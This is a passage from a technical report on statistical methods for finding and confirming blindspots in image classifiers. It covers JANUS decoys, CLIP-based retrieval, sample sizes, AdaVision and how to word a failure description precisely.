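Cherian and Candès also offer a less strict way to flag groups, which runs Benjamini–Hochberg on $p$-values from resampled data. They applied it to 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people will reoffend, and looked for groups, defined by race, sex and age, in which the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk was more than 5 points above average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the procedure flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Their proof covers overlapping groups when each outcome is either right or wrong, as it is for most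 image classifiers.

For groups found by a search, they recommend splitting the data, using one part to produce a short list of describable groups and the other to test that list. They did not test any of this on images, where someone would first have to decide which photos belong to each group.

### JANUS and its decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure that combines a correction for the number of hypotheses with a second set of data. The paper tests it on one language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answering questions about documents.

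An audit starts with a list of yes/no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long. The researchers fix the list before they see any of the errors they will analyse, and split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, they subtract the error rate on questions without it from the error rate on questions with it. To see how large a difference chance can produce, they make decoys by copying randomly chosen properties and shuffling each copy's yes and no labels across the questions. Each decoy has the same number of yeses as the original property but no connection to the errors.

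With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, let $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ be the numbers of each whose difference, in either direction, is at least $\tau$. The estimated share of false findings is

$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false alarms among the selected properties is at most 10%. Say there are 40 properties and 100 decoys. If 8 properties and 4 decoys have a difference of at least 25 points, the estimate is $0.4 \times 4 / 8 = 20\%$, which is above the limit. If 5 properties and 1 decoy reach 30 points, the estimate is 8%, and those 5 properties are tested on the holdout set. To pass, a property's difference must have the same sign there and be at least 10 points, and both groups must have enough questions.

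The researchers first ran JANUS on 160 questions they had written, each asking for a code hidden in linked tables. Half the questions required three lookups instead of one. The model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five involved the three-lookup chain, so they describe the same failure. The sixth was associated with fewer errors. On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed no properties.

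| Audit | Questions | Properties tested | Confirmed | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | Real 15-point difference confirmed by JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 160 | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% |

The false-report columns show how often each method confirmed at least one property after the researchers had shuffled the errors, which made every finding false. The last column comes from simulations with one real effect. JANUS needed a difference of 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit, to confirm that effect about 80% of the time. The two empty results are therefore little evidence about whether the model has moderate weaknesses on those benchmarks.

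The decoys offered no advantage over established methods. Benjamini–Hochberg at the same 10% level, applied to exact permutation tests and followed by the same holdout check, selected the same six properties, selected none on the benchmarks, and produced fewer false reports. Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 lowered JANUS's rate of false reports on LongBench v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%, still above the Benjamini–Hochberg rate.

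Both methods relied heavily on holdout data to screen out false alarms. On LongBench v2, JANUS selected something false in 23% of the shuffled runs before the holdout check and in 8.5% after it. In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one of these differences exceeded 95% of the decoys, and it shrank from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set. If the researchers had skipped the decoys and used only the holdout check, three of the 20 would have passed, and nobody knows whether those three are real.

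The same arithmetic would work for images, because it needs only a record of which answers were wrong and whether each example has each property. A team could test "at night" and "behind a fence" on its giraffe photos. The properties would have to come from somewhere other than the errors being tested, so a team that gets its hypotheses from Domino needs three separate sets of images, for Domino, discovery and holdout. Shuffling also treats examples as interchangeable, which consecutive dash-cam frames are not, since twenty frames of one snowy stop sign amount to little more than one observation.

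Image datasets are often much larger, which would reduce the number of missed effects. Repantis and colleagues give a formula for the holdout size needed to pass the 10-point check. Suppose the classifier misses 40% of giraffes at night and 20% of other giraffes. If 10% of the giraffe photos were taken at night, a holdout of about 180 giraffe photos would give an 80% chance of passing. If only 2% were, it would take about 860. Both figures leave out the discovery step, so the real requirement is higher.

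### What these remedies cannot repair

All of these methods assume that somebody can tell whether an image fits the hypothesis. With a description like "giraffes that are hard to make out", two people will sort the same photos differently. A person who can see which photos the classifier missed may well decide that those are the hard ones, which brings selection back into the test set.

A holdout set drawn from the same collection also shares its faults. The mislabelled photos of tench from ImageNet would probably end up in both halves of a split, and a test on the second half would confirm that the classifier fails on them. Cherian and Candès extend their bounds to some changes in the mix of images, such as a larger share of night photos, but only by reweighting the kinds of images already in the audit data. If all the night photos come from one game reserve, reweighting them won't show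 how well the classifier works in another.

Testing also cannot reveal a blindspot that nobody proposed. For example, an analyst might correctly rule out snow, fog and graffiti as blindspots while the stop-sign detector still misses signs behind branches.

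## Checking a hypothesis on new images

A second set of images helps only if the analyst can find the photos in it that match the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find such photos in their user study, and the details of their procedure affect its results.

### Search, label, compare

The researchers first turned each hypothesis into a search phrase, usually of the form "a photo of a giraffe and ...". CLIP then ranked all the photos of that object by how well they matched the phrase. The researchers went through the top 80 and kept up to the first 40 that fitted the description. For each hypothesis with at least 15 matches, they compared the model's accuracy on the kept photos with its accuracy on the 100 photos that CLIP ranked highest for a phrase naming only the object.

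The researchers wrote a guide for deciding which photos fit a hypothesis. For "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", a photo counted if it showed at least one person and either the person was holding food or the giraffe had food in its mouth. The participant who wrote the hypothesis had already marked which of the 20 displayed photos fit it, and the researchers added a criterion only if it agreed with those marks. They chose the criteria without knowing which tool had produced the group or how often the model had failed on the marked photos.

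A labelling guide makes the labels repeatable, but it can change what a hypothesis means. By these criteria, a tourist posing in front of a giraffe that is eating from a tree counts as a person feeding a giraffe. If the model does badly on photos like that, the check will support a claim about feeding even though nobody in the photos is feeding a giraffe.

The photos in this check were also not entirely new. Johnson and colleagues searched the same test images that the tools had searched, and their account of the procedure doesn't mention removing the 20 on display. Suppose the model finds 80% of giraffes of every kind, but 10 of the 40 kept photos come from the display and the model missed all 10. If it is right on 24 of the other 30, its accuracy on the sample is 60%, which is 20 points below its accuracy on the class even though there is no blindspot (calculations in this section without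 a named source are this report's own).

### The same hypotheses under three versions of the check

Analysts need the reference sample because the photos CLIP ranks highest are not typical of their class. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photos. For airplanes, trains and giraffes, its detection rate was 8 to 15 points higher on the top photos than on the whole class. Johnson and colleagues suspected that CLIP favours iconic views, in which nothing blocks the object. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) supports this. In its examples, CLIP responds mainly to the most prominent object in a picture and barely locates a person when a plane or a bus dominates the scene. Skis showed the opposite pattern, with a detection rate of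 62% on the top photos and 74% on the whole class.

They therefore also scored the hypotheses in two other ways. One kept the same matching photos but compared them with the whole class. The other also changed the search. Every candidate photo already shows a giraffe, so the word "giraffe" in the phrase doesn't narrow the search, and CLIP may return photos that look especially giraffe-like but contain no zebras. The contrastive search instead ranks each photo by its similarity to "a photo of a giraffe and zebra" minus its similarity to "a photo of a giraffe".

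| Search | Compared with | All hypotheses correct | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis phrase | CLIP's top 100 for the object | 51% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Hypothesis phrase | Whole class | 37% | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Contrastive | Whole class | 68% | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Coherence did not predict correctness under any of the three versions, but the choice of version can change whether a particular hypothesis counts as correct. In the main analysis, which uses the reference sample, a broccoli hypothesis is correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photos is below 68%. With the whole class, the cutoff is 38%. A kind of broccoli photo on which the model scores 60% would therefore count as a blindspot in the main analysis, although the model does slightly better on it than on broccoli in general. For skis, the main analysis is stricter, with a cutoff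 of 42% compared with 54% for the whole class.

Which version is closest to the truth depends on how representative the retrieved photos are. Johnson and colleagues compared the two searches on five hypotheses, such as "a photo of broccoli with other food" and "a photo of many people standing outside a train", taking the top 80 photos for each. The model's accuracy was 65% on photos from the ordinary search and 35% on those from the contrastive search. But only 48% of the ordinary results fit the hypothesis, compared with 75% of the contrastive ones. Among the photos that hand labelling showed to fit, accuracy was 47% and 30%, which is a little over half the original difference. The rest of the difference must come from which matching photos each search returns. The contrastive search probably returns more photos in which the giraffe is hard to see, because they match the plain giraffe phrase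 poorly.

So 37% is probably too low and 68% too high. The 51% in between may be wrong, because it relies on the assumption that CLIP's bias toward easy views is equally strong in both searches. A phrase like "broccoli with other food" may well return fewer iconic views than "a photo of broccoli".

An analyst can get a more dependable accuracy estimate by combining the search with random sampling. Suppose a class has 2,000 photos, CLIP's top 80 include 38 matches, and the classifier gets 18 of those right, or 47%. The analyst also labels 200 photos drawn at random from the remaining 1,920 and finds 10 matches, of which the classifier gets 7 right. That suggests the remaining photos contain about 96 matches, with an accuracy of about 70%, which brings the estimate for all matches to about 64%. The 70% is imprecise because it is based on only ten photos, but using the search alone would have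 led the analyst to report 47%.

### How many images are enough

Even a perfectly random sample can give the wrong verdict if it is small. Suppose the model's accuracy is 80% on the class and 70% on the photos that fit a hypothesis. The true gap is 10 points, so the hypothesis is false under the 20-point rule. A sample of 15 photos will nevertheless show a gap of more than 20 points if the model gets 8 or fewer right, which happens with probability

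$$P(X \le 8) = \sum_{k=0}^{8} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{15-k} \approx 0.13$$

With 40 photos, the model would have to get 23 or fewer right, and the probability of that falls to about 6%. Small samples also often fail to show a real blindspot, such as a group where accuracy is 55% and the true gap is 25 points.

| Matching photos | False hypothesis (true gap 10 points) passes | True hypothesis (true gap 25 points) fails |
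|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13% | 45% |
| 40 | 6% | 32% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% |

These figures apply when the class accuracy is known exactly. Estimating it from a reference sample of 100 photos adds sampling error, which raises the chance that the false hypothesis passes to about 20% with 15 photos and 11% with 40. Testing many hypotheses requires a further correction.

An interval is more informative than a pass or a fail. If the model gets 9 of 15 photos right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 32% to 84%, which is compatible with either a severe blindspot or none. If it gets 24 of 40 right, the interval narrows to 43% to 75%. However, if the 15 photos in the first example are the only ones in the dataset that fit the description, and the analyst has labelled them all, then 60% is the model's accuracy on that group in that dataset, with no sampling error. The interval still matters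 for photos from elsewhere.

### Letting a model judge the matches

Larger samples require more labelling, and for some hypotheses poor search results add to it. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested models like CLIP on 79,000 examples, including searches for images that contain one thing but not another, and found that they often did no better than chance. In a search for rackets without people, the person labelling the results may therefore find fewer than 15 matches, and a true hypothesis would be dropped.

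*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP-like models still typically fail to handle "no" in a query, while multimodal language models are usually very good at simple yes/no questions about an image. An analyst can ask a multimodal language model "is there a person in this photo?" about every racket photo and reverse the answers, so labels are no longer limited to the photos a search returns.

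*GH-ESD* gets its score for how well an object fits a hypothesis in a similar way. It asks a vision-language model and compares the scores $z$ that the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no":

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The result is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the description fits. This suits descriptions with no sharp boundary, such as stop signs "far away from the camera", which Johnson and colleagues give as an example of a hypothesis too vague to label. *GH-ESD* checked whether errors rise with this score and accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" as a failure of the detectors it tested. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors did not rise consistently, and it had too few examples of cars almost completely hidden by trees to decide.

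However, the test could reject a real blindspot, because it considers only objects with a score above 0.5 and never compares the group with the rest of the class. Suppose a detector misses 60% of dumpsters that look like trucks, however strongly they resemble one, and 20% of all other dumpsters. This group is a blindspot, but its error rate needn't rise with the score.

Machine labels also contain mistakes, which usually make a gap look smaller. If a fifth of the photos in the group don't belong there, and the model does as well on those as on the class overall, a true gap of 25 points appears as 20. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this in their search with a Bayesian model of how label errors affect the measured weakness. Hand-checking a random sample of the labels would give the error rate needed for this correction.

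### AdaVision: refining a hypothesis by searching

In all of these checks, somebody writes a hypothesis and then tests it. AdaVision (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, 2023) lets a person change the hypothesis while looking at the evidence. It searches LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned web images, so it isn't limited to the developer's test set.

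The person types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP fetches matching images. The model under test labels them, and the person marks some of its answers as passes or failures and some images as off-topic. For the next round, AdaVision chooses up to three of the marked images, with a preference for confident failures, blends their embeddings with the topic's, and fetches images close to the result. Two small classifiers, which it retrains every round, put likely failures at the top of the list and likely off-topic images at the bottom. After a few rounds the images may be mostly of stop signs under snow, and the person can rename the topic to match. GPT-3, a language model, suggests further topics based on the ones that have produced the most failures.

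Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried the tool on strong models. Sixteen tested an image classifier on bananas and brooms, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and 8 tested a captioning model on scenes from kitchens and schools. Each person did one round with the full tool and one with a version that only searched for the topic as typed. They found close to twice as many failures with the full tool, and 28 of the 40 found at least one "bug" with it (a topic with 8 or 10 failures, depending on the task), compared with 16 using the limited version. For example, they found that the classifier often labels a banana on a kitchen countertop as a microwave.

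This definition of a bug counts failures without accounting for how many images were tested, so 10 failures from 20 images and 10 from 200 both qualify. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate check on 30 topics from AdaVision sessions, five for each of six objects. They searched LAION-5B using only each topic's name, excluded every image the users had already come across, and labelled the first 50 that fitted the topic.

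| Source of the descriptions | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| Domino, captions from word templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| "A photo of" the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation photos | 11.5% | 23.7% |

The participants tested ViT-H/14, a large classifier, and the ResNet-50 figures come from the same AdaVision topics without any new search. The comparison with Domino is somewhat unfair, because software wrote Domino's descriptions and people wrote or approved AdaVision's. Domino also had only ImageNet's validation photos to work with, and ViT-H/14 makes few errors on those. Still, Domino's captions show that a description can fit a group of images well without identifying what the model gets wrong. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" fits one Domino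 group well, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images like that.

The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for broccoli. The failure rate on the AdaVision topics is 27 points higher than on generic photos of the objects but only 17 points higher than on ImageNet, so by the 20-point rule the average topic would be a blindspot against the first baseline but not the second. The ImageNet failure rate is also inflated, because only the one official label counts as correct there, while Gao and colleagues accepted any object that was in the picture for web images.

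Then they tried to repair ViT-H/14 by training it briefly on 600 images, 20 from each topic. Accuracy on other images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. To test whether the repair held outside LAION-5B, they used matching photos from Google Images, and accuracy there rose by 13.9 points. Accuracy stayed at 88.4% on ImageNet as a whole and didn't fall on 19 contrasting topics, such as microwaves in kitchens, so the model had not simply learned to answer "banana" whenever it saw a countertop.

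Training on 600 generic photos of the same objects produced more than half of the improvement, raising accuracy on the topics to 82.5%. The images that AdaVision found added about 9 points. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* also reports in its appendix that accuracy rose from 61.0% to 74.7% on 12 other difficult topics, which the researchers chose as unrelated. Some of these were fairly close to the training topics, since "lemon on waffle" resembles "lemon on pancake". A successful repair therefore shows that the new images were useful, but it is weak evidence that the description of the failure was right.

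### Failures, counterexamples and confirmation bias

Once AdaVision has found some failures, it looks for more, which helps users find failures but makes it hard to tell how common they are. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), on how people interpret machine learning models, describes two habits that could make this worse. People tend to test a hypothesis by looking at cases where they expect it to hold (a positive test strategy), and once they believe it, they favour evidence that supports it (confirmation bias). An AdaVision user has reason to do both, since the images at the top of the list are the most likely failures and the study's instructions rewarded finding as many failing topics as possible.

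A subtler problem is that the software's classifier for sorting out off-topic images uses the tested model's answer as one of its inputs. If a user has marked several correctly classified images as off-topic, other correctly classified images may sink to the bottom of the list, and the model will look worse on the topic than it is. The 50-image check avoids this because it uses only the topic's name. However, Gao and colleagues don't describe hiding the model's answers from whoever decided which images fitted the topic, a precaution Johnson and colleagues took.

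Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should fetch examples that contradict the user's hypothesis, and expect this to reduce confirmation bias. They did not test this, but the review cites an experiment that gives it some support. When researchers told people to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis, the share who showed a closely related bias fell from 50% to 27.5%.

A hypothesis about accuracy can be correct despite counterexamples. The model in the user study found 83% of giraffes. If it found only 60% of those that people were feeding, the hypothesis that it does worse on feeding photos would be correct, even though it would find the giraffe in six out of ten of them. Counterexamples are more useful for improving the wording of a hypothesis. Suppose the feeding photos the model gets right show the whole animal, and those it misses show only a head over a fence. If the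 model also misses giraffes' heads in photos without people, "only the head is visible" is a better hypothesis than "people are feeding it". The analyst then needs new photos to test the new wording.

*VLSlice* plots every image in a larger set by its similarity to the group and by the model's behaviour on it, so images that resemble the group but don't share its behaviour stand out. Users can then remove these outliers from the group. If they do so only because the outliers contradict the hypothesis, they discard counterexamples, and the model's behaviour on the group will look more uniform than it is.

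### Labelling the uncertain cases

If a person labels a few hundred photos as fitting or not fitting a hypothesis, a small classifier can learn the distinction and label the rest. The most useful photos for the person to label are those the classifier is least sure about. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on online comments from a toxicity dataset. They represented each comment by activations from the language model Llama 3.1 and tried to recover groups such as comments that mention women or comments that readers disagreed with.

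Labeling the comments the classifier was uncertain about worked better than labeling random ones. For the "disagree" group, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels. Groups defined by identity were easier to classify, probably because their comments share particular words. For some of the groups defined by readers' reactions, accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. The study did not include images, but "giraffes at night" would presumably be closer to the easier groups and "giraffes that are hard to make out" to the harder ones.

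An accuracy of 85.8% may also be too low for measuring a performance gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 giraffe photos fit a hypothesis, and the classifier mislabels 142 of the 1,000, missing 20 that fit and including 122 that don't. About 60% of the resulting 202 photos don't belong in the group, and a true gap of 25 points would shrink to about 10 if the model does as well on the wrongly included photos as on the class. The 250 labelled photos aren't enough to check for this, because the classifier selected them for being borderline. The analyst still needs a person to check a random sample of the photos the classifier accepts and another of those it rejects.

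## How broadly to describe a failure

A hypothesis can pass a check on new images and still describe the failure too narrowly or too broadly. Suppose a classifier does poorly on every giraffe photographed at night. "Giraffes at night beside a lake" will show about as large a performance gap as "giraffes at night", but it leaves out most of the failures. "Giraffes without blue sky behind them" may also show a gap, even though it includes many photos that the classifier handles well. To choose between descriptions, an analyst has to check how the classifier does on images that fit one description but not the other.

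### Tench without people, or tench underwater

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) introduced a program that shows which internal features a network uses for each class. For tench, one of ImageNet's fish classes, the researchers found no features that respond to fish or water, but many that respond to fingers, hands and people. They then looked at the training photos, most of which show a person holding the fish.

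Based on this observation, Plumb and colleagues suspected a blindspot, "tench without people holding them", and looked for it on a map of the training photos made the same way as PlaneSpot's. The map suggested that the classifier did about as well on tench in a net as on tench in someone's hands, but worse on tench underwater. To check, they collected 40 photos of each kind from Google Images.

| Web photos of tench | Correct | Accuracy |
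|---|---|---|
| Held by a person | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| In a net | 39 of 40 | 98% |
| Underwater | 35 of 40 | 88% |

They concluded that the original description was too broad. If they are right, a developer who collected more photos of tench in nets would gain almost nothing.

The evidence for this revision is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the classifier were equally accurate on both kinds of photo. For the held and underwater photos, $p \approx 0.055$ (this and the figures below are this report's own calculations). Pooling the held and net photos, for 79 correct out of 80, lowers $p$ to about 0.015, but it assumes that net photos belong with held ones, which is the point in dispute. Comparing the net and underwater photos directly gives $p \approx 0.20$.

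Plumb and colleagues chose the three categories after looking at the training photos. This alone does little harm, because they measured accuracy on other photos and their account suggests that they expected the underwater photos to stand out before collecting them. If so, the p-value of 0.015 is fair. If they had decided how to pool the categories only after seeing the results, their comparison would be one of six they could have made among the three categories, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the p-value to about 0.09.

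The web photos also differ from ImageNet's because a search engine tends to return clear pictures. Some of the photos of held tench could even be training photos, since ImageNet's photos came from the web too. The 95% interval for accuracy on the underwater photos is 73% to 96%. The observed drop of 11 points from the other photos would count as a blindspot under the 10-point margin that Domino's designers used, but not under the 20-point rule.

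About 90 photos of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A better design would also separate the two features, being underwater and the absence of people. A photo of a tench in a net may well include the angler's hands, so it doesn't cleanly test the absence of people. Photos of tench lying alone on the grass and photos of divers holding tench underwater would separate the features. If accuracy is high on the grass photos and low on the diver photos, "underwater" is the better description.

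### Brown-haired women, or brown-haired people

Descriptions can also be too narrow. To illustrate how their tool, Domino, handles correlations, Eyuboglu and colleagues showed the groups it returned in three test cases. Plumb and colleagues noticed that when the planted blindspot was people with brown hair, the returned photos were of women with brown hair. When it was smiling people, the photos were of smiling women. The third case is the men wearing glasses mentioned earlier. In all three, a user might suspect gender bias, although the researchers had defined the planted blindspots without regard to gender.

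Eyuboglu and colleagues drew these cases at random from 45 of Domino's successes, in which its top five phrases included the exact name of the planted blindspot and more than 80% of the group's 25 most typical images belonged to that blindspot. A user can't tell from either measure that brown-haired men are missing.

The published figure shows only three or four photos per group, which is little evidence of a pattern. If two thirds of the brown-haired people in the dataset were women, four photos drawn at random would all show women about a fifth of the time. Domino's embedding, CLIP, might also have produced the pattern. If CLIP places photos of women close together, Domino can split brown-haired people by gender even when the classifier errs equally often on men and women. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on web data may bring society's biases into the groups and their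 descriptions.

The neighbouring group here is brown-haired men. If accuracy on them is as low as on brown-haired women, the description should drop the word "women". If it is close to the class average, the narrower description is right. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools could let users compare the images inside a group with those outside it, which would make a missing neighbouring group easier to notice.

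Neighbours can also reveal failures that a familiar description leaves out. Blond men are a well-known blindspot of classifiers trained to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits. On the map for this class, Plumb and colleagues also found a region of blond women playing sports, where the classifier's average confidence was only 50%. These may be two separate failures, or the classifier may do badly whenever the hair isn't long and loose, as it often isn't during sports. Nobody seems to have tested which is true, but testing the classifier on photos of long-haired blond men and short-haired blond women would help settle it.

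### When to merge two groups

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) reports two blindspots for ties in COCO. Its method, SPIRE, hides one object in a photo and records whether the classifier changes its answer about another. Hiding a person often changed the answer about a tie, and so did hiding a cat. In the training data, 95% of photos with a tie include a person, compared with 54% of all photos, and 1% include a cat, compared with 4% of all photos. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a person as a sign that a tie is present and a cat as a sign that it isn't.

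The two resulting blindspots are "ties without people" and "ties with cats". The later blindspot study treats the second as part of the first, although the cat photos form a separate region on its map. Merging them makes sense because "ties without people" already covers the cat photos, so listing both as separate failures would count those photos twice. According to Plumb and colleagues, a person often has to combine several groups in this way to reach the most general description of a blindspot.

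Analysts still need to check the classifier's accuracy on each part of the merged group. By the rounded figures, cats appear in about a fifth of the tie photos without people. Suppose the classifier is 80% accurate on all ties, 20% on ties with cats but no people, and 75% on the other ties without people. Its accuracy on the merged group would be 64%, which is 16 points lower than on all ties, and the cat photos would account for three quarters of that gap. "Ties with cats" would then be a good description of the failure, whereas "ties without people" would be misleading. If accuracy were 40% on both parts, the merged description would be correct and shorter than describing each part.

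Similarly low confidence in two regions isn't enough to justify merging them. The map for ties also has a region of photos with buses, in which the driver often wears the tie. These photos contain a person, so they don't fit "ties without people". Plumb and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bus misleads the classifier or the tie is too small to see once the software shrinks the photo. They had the same doubt about cups. The published blindspot was "cups without dining tables", but the classifier's performance varied among such photos, and one weak region was cups in sports stadiums, which take up much less of the picture than cups on a table. Comparing cups of the same size with and without a table would show whether "small cups" is the better description.

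The descriptions of tench, ties and cups all name something that is missing. Such descriptions tend to be broad, because "without people" covers every scene that has no people in it. They also tend to come from a guess about what the classifier relies on. Describing what the failing photos do show, such as murky water or a cat, gives the analyst something narrower to test.

### Two correct lists of the same failures

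Two different lists of blindspots can be equally correct, as with the orange and striped squares in the section on SpotCheck. Plumb and colleagues describe the general case as a model that fails whenever feature X or feature Y is present. For example, X could be night and Y a fence in an invented set of 1,000 giraffe photos.

| Photos | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Day, no fence | 700 | 90% |
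| Night, no fence | 100 | 40% |
| Day, fence | 100 | 40% |
| Night, fence | 100 | 40% |

One analyst reports "giraffes at night" and "giraffes behind fences by day". Another reports "giraffes behind fences" and "giraffes at night with no fence". Both lists cover exactly the same 300 photos. Accuracy is 75% on the whole class and 40% on each of the four described groups, so every description passes with a gap of 35 points. Further accuracy tests could not show that one list is better than the other.

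A third analyst could report "giraffes at night" and "giraffes behind fences". This list is probably the most useful, since each description is short and gives one condition that a photographer can look for. But the two groups overlap, so their sizes add up to 400 photos instead of 300, and the report should give the size of the overlap.

The list is right only if each condition lowers accuracy by itself. Suppose the classifier were 90% accurate on giraffes behind fences by day. Its accuracy would then be 65% on all the fence photos and 80% on the class. That is still a gap of 15 points, but all of it would come from the fence photos taken at night. Checking the fence photos taken by day would show that the fence makes no difference there.

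The number of blindspots therefore depends partly on wording. The failures in the table count as two blindspots on any of the three lists, three if someone reports each low row separately, and one if someone describes them all as "at night or behind a fence". Readers can't learn much about how bad a model is from "We found twelve blindspots" unless the report also gives the number of distinct images those blindspots cover.

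### Wording a summary

*Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) recommends that researchers borrow two habits from medicine when they generalise from test results: precise definitions of the population and contrasting controls. For a blindspot, the population is the set of images that fit the description in a named dataset. The control is the nearest group that doesn't fit it. From the cases above, a summary of a blindspot should meet the following conditions:

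- Before widening or narrowing a description, the analyst has measured accuracy on a neighbouring group that differs in one feature.
- If the description merges several groups, the summary gives the size and accuracy of each.
- It names the classifier and the dataset, and gives the accuracy on the group, the baseline and the number of images behind each figure.
- It says how many hypotheses the analyst tried and whether the wording was final before the test.

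For the tench, such a summary could read: "On photos from Google Images, the classifier recognised 35 of 40 tench underwater and 79 of 80 tench in a net or held by a person. We chose these three categories after looking at ImageNet's training photos. We have not measured the difference on ImageNet's test photos." This is longer than "the model fails on tench underwater", but readers can see that the failure is modest and the claim covers web photos.

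Naming the dataset matters because the same classifier can look excellent on one mix of images and poor on another, and a writer who omits the dataset could defend either description. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar trained a model to tell runways from streets. Its average precision, a score that rewards ranking runways above streets, was 95.0 out of 100 on COCO's own photos and 48.9 on a mix in which airplanes were equally common in both kinds of scene.

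### From several blindspots to a claim about the model

Even after several blindspots are confirmed, saying that the model "cannot handle" something is usually wrong. The classifier recognised seven in eight of the underwater tench, and the racket classifier from the first section found 41% of the rackets photographed without people. Low recall also supports only a claim about misses. The racket classifier reports nonexistent rackets only in photos with people, but its false-alarm rate is just half a percentage point higher there than in photos without people, which is too small a difference to show that it reports rackets wherever there are players. Nearly all of COCO's racket photos include a person (99% in the training data), so the failure on rackets photographed without people affects about one in a hundred of them, though it could affect most photos in a shop's catalogue.

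A general claim about a classifier should also account for how many cases were checked. SPIRE examined about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 for which hiding one object changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. At that threshold, "this classifier relies on surrounding objects" is true of about 1% of the pairs, though weaker reliance may be common. A reader who saw only a list of the 29 could easily think the problem was widespread. Likewise, three confirmed night-time blindspots don't show that a model does poorly on night photos in general. To support that claim, an analyst would have to measure accuracy on night photos for all the classes, including those where no tool had flagged a problem.

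*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects over-general conclusions of this kind from research on language models. Some came from test sets that contained only questions a particular model had answered wrongly. Bowman points out that such a set can be built for any model that ever makes a mistake, so the resulting 0% accuracy doesn't measure the model's ability. A candidate group made up mostly of errors has the same defect. It also makes comparisons between models unfair. If two classifiers are each 80% accurate and err independently, then on a test made up of the first one's errors, the first scores 0% and the second 80%.

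Other conclusions were out of date. In 2017, researchers showed that adding misleading sentences to a reading test fooled the best systems of the time. The strongest scored 39 out of 100, but a system from 2019 scored 69 on the same test. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a limitation of "current deep learning systems". Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who describes a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. This applies to image classifiers too, since ResNet-50 failed about twice as often as the larger ViT-H/14 on the failing topics that AdaVision's users found. Bowman also thinks that exaggerating a model's weaknesses can backfire, because people who see the system working for them will stop believing its critics, even about real harms.

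"The model is biased" is also ambiguous. Suppose a classifier is 60% accurate on people with brown hair and 85% accurate on everyone else, regardless of gender. The test set has 400 women and 100 men with brown hair, and 600 women and 900 men with other hair colours. Accuracy is then 75% for women and 82.5% for men. The classifier is less accurate for women overall, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use it. But it is equally accurate for women and men with the same hair colour, so a developer who tried to improve its accuracy on women in general would be working on the wrong problem. A summary should give both comparisons.

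Claims about a whole family of models are the hardest to support. Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, tended to classify these images by texture, while people went by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture.

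In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment's design favoured this result. The texture filled the background as well as the object, and it included colours and fragments of outline. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys local shape. With a modern training recipe, it kept 62% after the shuffling.

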